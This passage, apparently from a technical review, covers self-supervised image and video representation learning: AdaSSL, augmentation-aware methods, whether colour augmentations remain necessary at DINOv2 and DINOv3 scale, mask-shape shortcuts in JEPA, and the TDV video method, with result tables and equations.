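$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}\big((x,r),\,x^+\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(r),$$

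where $x$ and $x^+$ are the two images and $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty on $r$. Without the penalty, $r$ could contain a complete copy of the second representation, and training would succeed however little the first one contained. An identity from information theory shows why the penalty has this form:

$$I(f(x);f(x^+)) = I(f(x),r;\,f(x^+)) - I(r;\,f(x^+)\mid f(x)).$$

The left side is how much information the two representations share, which the method tries to increase. Copying the second image into $r$ increases the first term on the right, but the second term cancels the gain. AdaSSL has two versions. The variational one penalises $r$ for being hard to predict from the first image alone, and the sparse one penalises the number of non-zero entries in $r$, on the assumption that only a few things usually change at once.

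The largest gains are on synthetic data. On 3DIdent, a set of rendered teapots, linear regression recovered the position, lighting, colour and other factors with an average $R^2$ of 0.34 after contrastive training on augmented views. Most of the improvement came from using natural pairs, here pairs of scenes that differed in only some factors, which raised the average to 0.82. AdaSSL raised it further to 0.93. In artificial videos of moving digits whose speed changed at random, AdaSSL retained both the digit and its speed better than standard methods.

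To test on real photographs, Zhang and colleagues paired different CelebA pictures of the same celebrity. They then used linear probes to predict 40 facial attributes of people absent from training. The table gives F1 scores for the variational version. For the last row, the researchers supplied the true attribute differences instead of inferring $r$.

| Training | Weak augmentation | Strong augmentation |
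|---|---|---|
| Two views of one photograph, InfoNCE | 0.270 | 0.597 |
| Two photographs of one person, InfoNCE | 0.547 | 0.578 |
| Two photographs of one person, AdaSSL | 0.578 | 0.601 |
| Two photographs of one person, true differences given | 0.682 | 0.678 |

With weak augmentation, natural pairs doubled the score. With the strong augmentation people normally use, AdaSSL beat ordinary training by only 0.005. That lead depended on an extra augmented view to help AdaSSL infer $r$, and without this view its score was 0.587. The gain was larger with BYOL, where the score rose from 0.537 to 0.570. The last row shows that a better estimate of the differences could still help a lot.

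Video supplies natural pairs without labels, but pairing the CelebA photographs required knowing which ones showed the same person. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired wildlife photographs by species and then deliberately corrupted some of the pairs. AdaSSL lost accuracy more slowly than InfoNCE as the share of bad pairs grew, so the labels do not have to be perfect.

### What the methods require

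The table summarises what each method requires from a designer and what it preserves. Gains are relative to the matching loss that each method builds on.

| Method | Known in advance | Information kept | Measured gain | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate spaces | Which augmentations to protect | Colour, rotation | Birds: 36.7% to 39.6% | Four views instead of two; −1.8 points on ImageNet categories | 100 ImageNet categories |
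| AugSelf | Settings of each augmentation | Crop position, colour | Flowers: 88.1% to 90.7% | Small prediction networks; −0.9 points on full ImageNet | Gain from 100 ImageNet categories |
| STAR | Settings of each augmentation | Changes due to augmentation | Average of 11 tasks: 68.4% to 71.2% | 8 or 16 experts during training | Small photographs; 100 ImageNet categories |
| SER | Exact effect of each change on the patch grid | Rotation, flips, scale | ImageNet: 68.4% to 69.3%; detection: 22.5 to 24.2 | 0.8% more computation | Full ImageNet |
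| AdaSSL | Which images form a pair | Differences within pairs | Facial attributes: 0.597 to 0.601 | Small additional networks and an extra view | Synthetic scenes and videos; faces; wildlife |

These gains can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different encoders, datasets and tasks. Even the two oldest methods are difficult to compare. Lee and colleagues could not obtain the code for the separate spaces, and their own MoCo baseline scored 32.2% on birds, where Xiao and colleagues had reported 36.7%. AugSelf gained 4.8 points over its baseline, more than the 2.9 gained by the separate-spaces version that protected colour and rotation, but AugSelf's final score of 37.0% was lower than that version's.

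## Are hand-chosen augmentations still needed at large scale?

The methods in the previous section keep the standard augmentations and add a second objective to undo part of their effect. A simpler option is to drop the augmentations that remove useful information. This worked badly for SimCLR, because an encoder trained only on crops could match crops of the same image by colour. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) showed that dropping augmentations can work well if the training set is large enough.

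The study used DINOv2, which trains without negatives. A student network receives crops of a photograph and learns to match the output of a teacher network, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. In a second objective, the student learns to predict the teacher's vectors for patches hidden from it.

### Four sets of augmentations

Moutakanni and colleagues compared four settings.

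| Setting | Changes of colour and sharpness | Random rescaling of crops | Demands invariance to colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Different for each view | Yes | Yes |
| Shared | The same for all views of a photograph | Yes | No |
| Crop and resize | None | Yes | No |
| Crop only | None | No | No |

The original setting has two effects that earlier experiments could not separate. It gives the encoder many recoloured versions of every photograph, which is like having more training data, and it trains the encoder to give those versions similar representations. The shared setting has only the first effect, because the encoder still trains on recoloured photographs but is never trained to match two different colourings of the same one.

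In the earlier example with four shapes and four colours, two views that get independent random colours share only the shape, or 2 bits. If they get the same random colour, they also share that colour, for a total of 4 bits, and a sufficient encoder has to keep both shape and colour. However, giving both views the same colour lets the encoder match them by their colour histograms again. If this shared setting works about as well as the original setting, then neither invariance to colour nor protection from the colour shortcut can be the main benefit of the augmentations.

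Moutakanni and colleagues concluded that augmentations help mainly by adding variety to the training data, which matters less when there are more real photographs. DINOv2's training set has 142 million images. With enough data, the encoder trained with cropping alone reached state-of-the-art results, using less augmentation than any earlier encoder of its type.

*From SRA to Self-Flow* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a technique for training image generators, which applies two noise levels to the same image. It found that the benefit came mainly from data augmentation, although researchers had credited the technique with adding a form of self-supervision.

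An encoder may lose information about a transformation even when training doesn't require invariance to it. When Xiao and colleagues gave both views of an image the same rotation, they recovered only about an eighth of the lost orientation accuracy. Good scores when both views share the same augmentation are therefore weak evidence about how much colour the encoder retains.

The results were mixed on images unlike ordinary photographs. Removing augmentations mostly helped on satellite images and chest X-rays, but some of the reduced settings did worse on traffic signs, possibly because invariance to brightness is valid for signs, whereas brightness in an X-ray can carry medical information. Traffic signs are also generally difficult for this family of encoders. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues report in *DINOv3* (2025) that the largest DINOv2 reaches 78.2% accuracy on German traffic signs, compared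 with 87.5% for its successor DINOv3 and 94.8% for PE-core, an encoder trained with captions. They attribute the remaining gap to the lack of text in DINOv3's training.

### Why small experiments gave the opposite answer

Earlier experiments found that removing even one augmentation, such as colour jitter or random rescaling, lowered linear-probe accuracy. Moutakanni and colleagues argue that limited computing budgets can lead researchers to the wrong general conclusion. Suppose a lab has enough computing power to train a network on one billion images, counting repeats. If the images come from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, each one appears nearly 800 times, and recolouring makes the repeats less alike. With 142 million photographs, each appears only about seven times, so there is much less need for artificial variety.

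In *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions*, Daithankar, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) trained networks to treat a partly hidden photograph as similar to the complete one. They varied how much was hidden, because hiding more makes the assumption of similarity stronger. With 0.1% of ImageNet, hiding 50% worked best and beat hiding 30% by more than 12 percentage points. With all of ImageNet, hiding 30% worked better than hiding 50%. Hiding 10% also gained on hiding 50% as the data grew, but it was still behind with the largest dataset. That dataset was less than a hundredth the size of DINOv2's, so the results show the direction of the trend but not whether the best amount of masking eventually approaches zero.

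The same researchers also removed parts of the training recipe of DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, one after another. With the full recipe, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 24.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when they removed the augmentations other than cropping, to 13.6% when they also removed the small crops, and to 8.0% when they stopped randomly cropping one of the two remaining views. Without any random cropping, accuracy was 0.8% and training collapsed, meaning that the encoder gave nearly the same output for every image. The low starting accuracy suggests a small training budget, and Moutakanni and colleagues would also expect augmentations to matter in that case.

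Recent work also finds that the choice of augmentations matters for small or specialised datasets. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad and colleagues (2026) trained SimCLR on about 214,000 photographs of 4,271 plant species. With only crops and flips, the model did poorly compared with supervised training. The usual augmentations were not well suited to the task either, but a set designed for plants came close to the supervised result.

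*Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging* (2026) changed DINOv2's augmentations one at a time on scientific images. The choice made a large difference:

| Augmentations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original set | 66.7% |
| Plus Gaussian noise | 67.0% |
| Plus quarter turns | 57.8% |
| Plus vertical flips | 31.3% |
| Plus changes of brightness and contrast | 77.3% |
| Full set adapted to the instrument | 80.4% |

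A network trained from scratch with labels scored 66.6%, so pre-training with the original augmentations brought almost no benefit. Flips and quarter turns conflicted with how the instrument produces its images, whereas brightness and contrast vary between real measurements. The experiment shows that a badly chosen invariance can still badly harm a modern encoder, at least when the training data are specialised.

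Other researchers keep the augmentations. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) varied the number, size and type of crops in DINOv2-style training but kept the colour changes unchanged because they are necessary at smaller scale. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) used crops, flips, intensity changes and blur. The 2024 result depends on a large training set, so these papers don't contradict it, but that requirement limits how many people can use it.

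### Predicting what is hidden

Some encoders are trained without matching recoloured views. I-JEPA, for images, and V-JEPA, for video, predict the representation of the hidden part of an input from the visible part. This does not explicitly require invariance to colour, but researchers still have to decide what to hide.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, explain how a poor choice creates a shortcut. Let $x_C$ be the visible patches, $f$ the encoder and $t$ the teacher's vector for the hidden patches. With the best possible predictor, the squared-error loss is

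$$\mathbb{E}\operatorname{Var}[t\mid f(x_C)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\operatorname{Var}[t\mid x_C].$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the target given the encoder's output. The right side is the uncertainty given all the visible pixels, and no encoder can do better. If blending the colours of neighbouring patches already comes close to this limit, training does not push the encoder to learn about objects. The problem can reinforce itself. The teacher is an average of past students, so students that learn only simple local patterns produce a teacher whose vectors are easy to predict from such patterns.

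To test this, Xie and Alanwar trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet categories. They hid the same number of patches each time but changed the arrangement. The table gives linear-probe accuracy for encoders that predict representations, as I-JEPA does, and for encoders that predict the hidden pixels.

| Hidden area | Predicting representations | Predicting pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Strips one patch high | 40.3% | 52.9% |
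| Scattered patches | 40.8% | 55.1% |
| Twelve small blocks | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Four blocks | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Two blocks | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| One block | 62.9% | 58.3% |

Strips cover as much of the picture as blocks, but every hidden patch has visible neighbours above or below it, so local blending can fill it in. The arrangement mattered much less for pixel prediction, where the encoder can't make its own target easier. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the moving teacher with a fixed one, the gap between scattered patches and blocks shrank from 19 points to 1.5, which is good evidence that the shortcut depends on the moving teacher.

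Hiding larger areas doesn't always help, because the encoder also needs enough visible context near each hidden patch. In a video experiment with V-JEPA's usual masks, making 100 of the hidden patches visible raised accuracy from 36.0% to 48.7%. Removing whole frames worked worst, since neighbouring frames show almost the same picture. These experiments used small datasets, so they don't show whether large encoders are equally sensitive to the shape of the mask.

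Predictive training can also discard information. *OmniRAS* (2026), which trains video encoders for robot-assisted surgery, lists as an advantage that V-JEPA doesn't have to reconstruct visual details it can't infer, such as smoke or reflections on wet tissue. But a system that warns surgeons about smoke would need that information. Ouattara and colleagues' weather test also suggests such a loss, since I-JEPA did slightly worse on it than an encoder trained on recoloured views.

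Researchers have also reintroduced colour changes when training sets are small. *Escaping The Big Data Paradigm in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) combined masked prediction with colour jitter, greyscale conversion and blur.

### What the large encoders use

DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, and its main training set contains 1.69 billion images selected from about 17 billion on Instagram. It still learns by matching features between different augmented views of the same image, as Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* describes. Each image supplies two large crops and eight small ones, and in half of the large crops, between 10% and 50% of the patches are hidden from the student network.

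Four of the five researchers behind the 2024 experiment also worked on DINOv3, but the DINOv3 paper concentrates on data selection, model size and local detail, so it doesn't settle whether colour changes are still useful at this scale. Some users of its recipe have kept them. For example, *HERO* (2026), an encoder for tissue images, includes colour changes in the student's views. It leaves them out only for a frozen earlier copy of the network, which is used as a reference for local detail and benefits from a cleaner image.

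The V-JEPA line uses less augmentation. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained encoders with up to a billion parameters on 22 million samples, mostly videos. Its published settings include random resized crops that keep 30% to 100% of the picture, and large masks that cover the same region in every frame, but no colour changes. *Time-JEPA* (2026), a video encoder for driving, robot manipulation and human motion, uses the same range of crop sizes and does not flip videos horizontally. This is sensible for driving, because a mirrored video would show traffic on the wrong side of the road.

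Colour changes are now optional in at least one leading line of encoders, but both the DINO and V-JEPA lines still depend on cropping and masking. The video results don't show the effect of dropping colour changes alone, because V-JEPA 2 also differs from DINOv3 in its data and objective.

### Does scale remove the problem?

Cropping and masking rely on one part of an image revealing what matters about the rest. When it doesn't, as in Purushwalkam and Gupta's example where one crop shows a sofa and the other a refrigerator, a larger training set doesn't correct the invalid invariance. A tenth of DINOv3's training batches still contain only ImageNet images, whose centred objects suit cropping.

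The crop-only result also only partly resolves the original shortcut problem. High accuracy on ImageNet shows that the encoder learned about objects, but not that it ignores low-level cues. Two crops of one photograph share the same camera and JPEG setting, and without blur or rescaling, little disturbs the traces these leave. Moutakanni and colleagues did not test for every such cue. Further tests are worthwhile because Ramos and colleagues found that encoders trained without strong augmentation retain more information about how images were processed.

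More data does not necessarily weaken a spurious correlation. If 99% of cow photographs show grass, collecting a hundred times as many from the same source leaves the share at 99%. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut is learned first even when the supply of fresh examples is unlimited. A larger dataset can also have stronger spurious correlations, as Stojnić and colleagues found for JPEG settings in the larger ImageNet. Larger models are not a reliable fix either, since the largest pathology encoders were not always the most robust.

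Data selection therefore matters as well as the amount of data. In shorter training runs, Siméoni and colleagues found that using DINOv3's selected images instead of the raw collection raised linear-probe accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 87.0% on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs. In *V-JEPA 2*, filtering one large set of YouTube videos raised average accuracy by 1.4 points, while expanding the training set from 2 million to 22 million samples raised it by 1.0 point.

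Longer training caused a new loss of information in DINOv3. ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but after about 200,000 steps the network became worse at marking out objects in a picture, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version fell below its early level. The vectors for individual patches had become more like the summary of the whole image. To repair this, Siméoni and colleagues used an earlier copy of the network as a reference and added the loss

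$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \|X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top}\|^2.$$

The rows of $X_S$ and $X_G$ are the patch vectors of the current network and the earlier copy, all scaled to length 1, so the two products contain the similarity of every pair of patches. The patch vectors can change as long as these similarities stay close to the earlier ones. Scale alone had worsened the decline in performance on local tasks, and reversing it took this new objective. Performance on those tasks recovered within 10,000 steps, with little effect on recognition.

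Daithankar and colleagues went further and removed cropping and masking. Their method, TDV, learns from consecutive video frames. One network encodes the current frame as $z_t$, another encodes the change between frames as $\Delta z_t$, and training makes $z_t+\Delta z_t$ match the representation of the next frame. Since the method models the change explicitly, the encoder doesn't have to discard it.

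TDV tracked pixel movement better than DINO in three of four comparisons. With the smaller network on the easier version of the test, its average error was 9.8 pixels, against 13.0 for DINO. But its nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was only 8.8%, which Daithankar and colleagues attribute largely to the lack of anything that teaches invariance, such as crops. They expect methods with weaker assumptions to benefit more from scale, but TDV has not yet done so. Larger video datasets did not improve it, and the larger network was worse than the smaller one at segmenting objects in street scenes.
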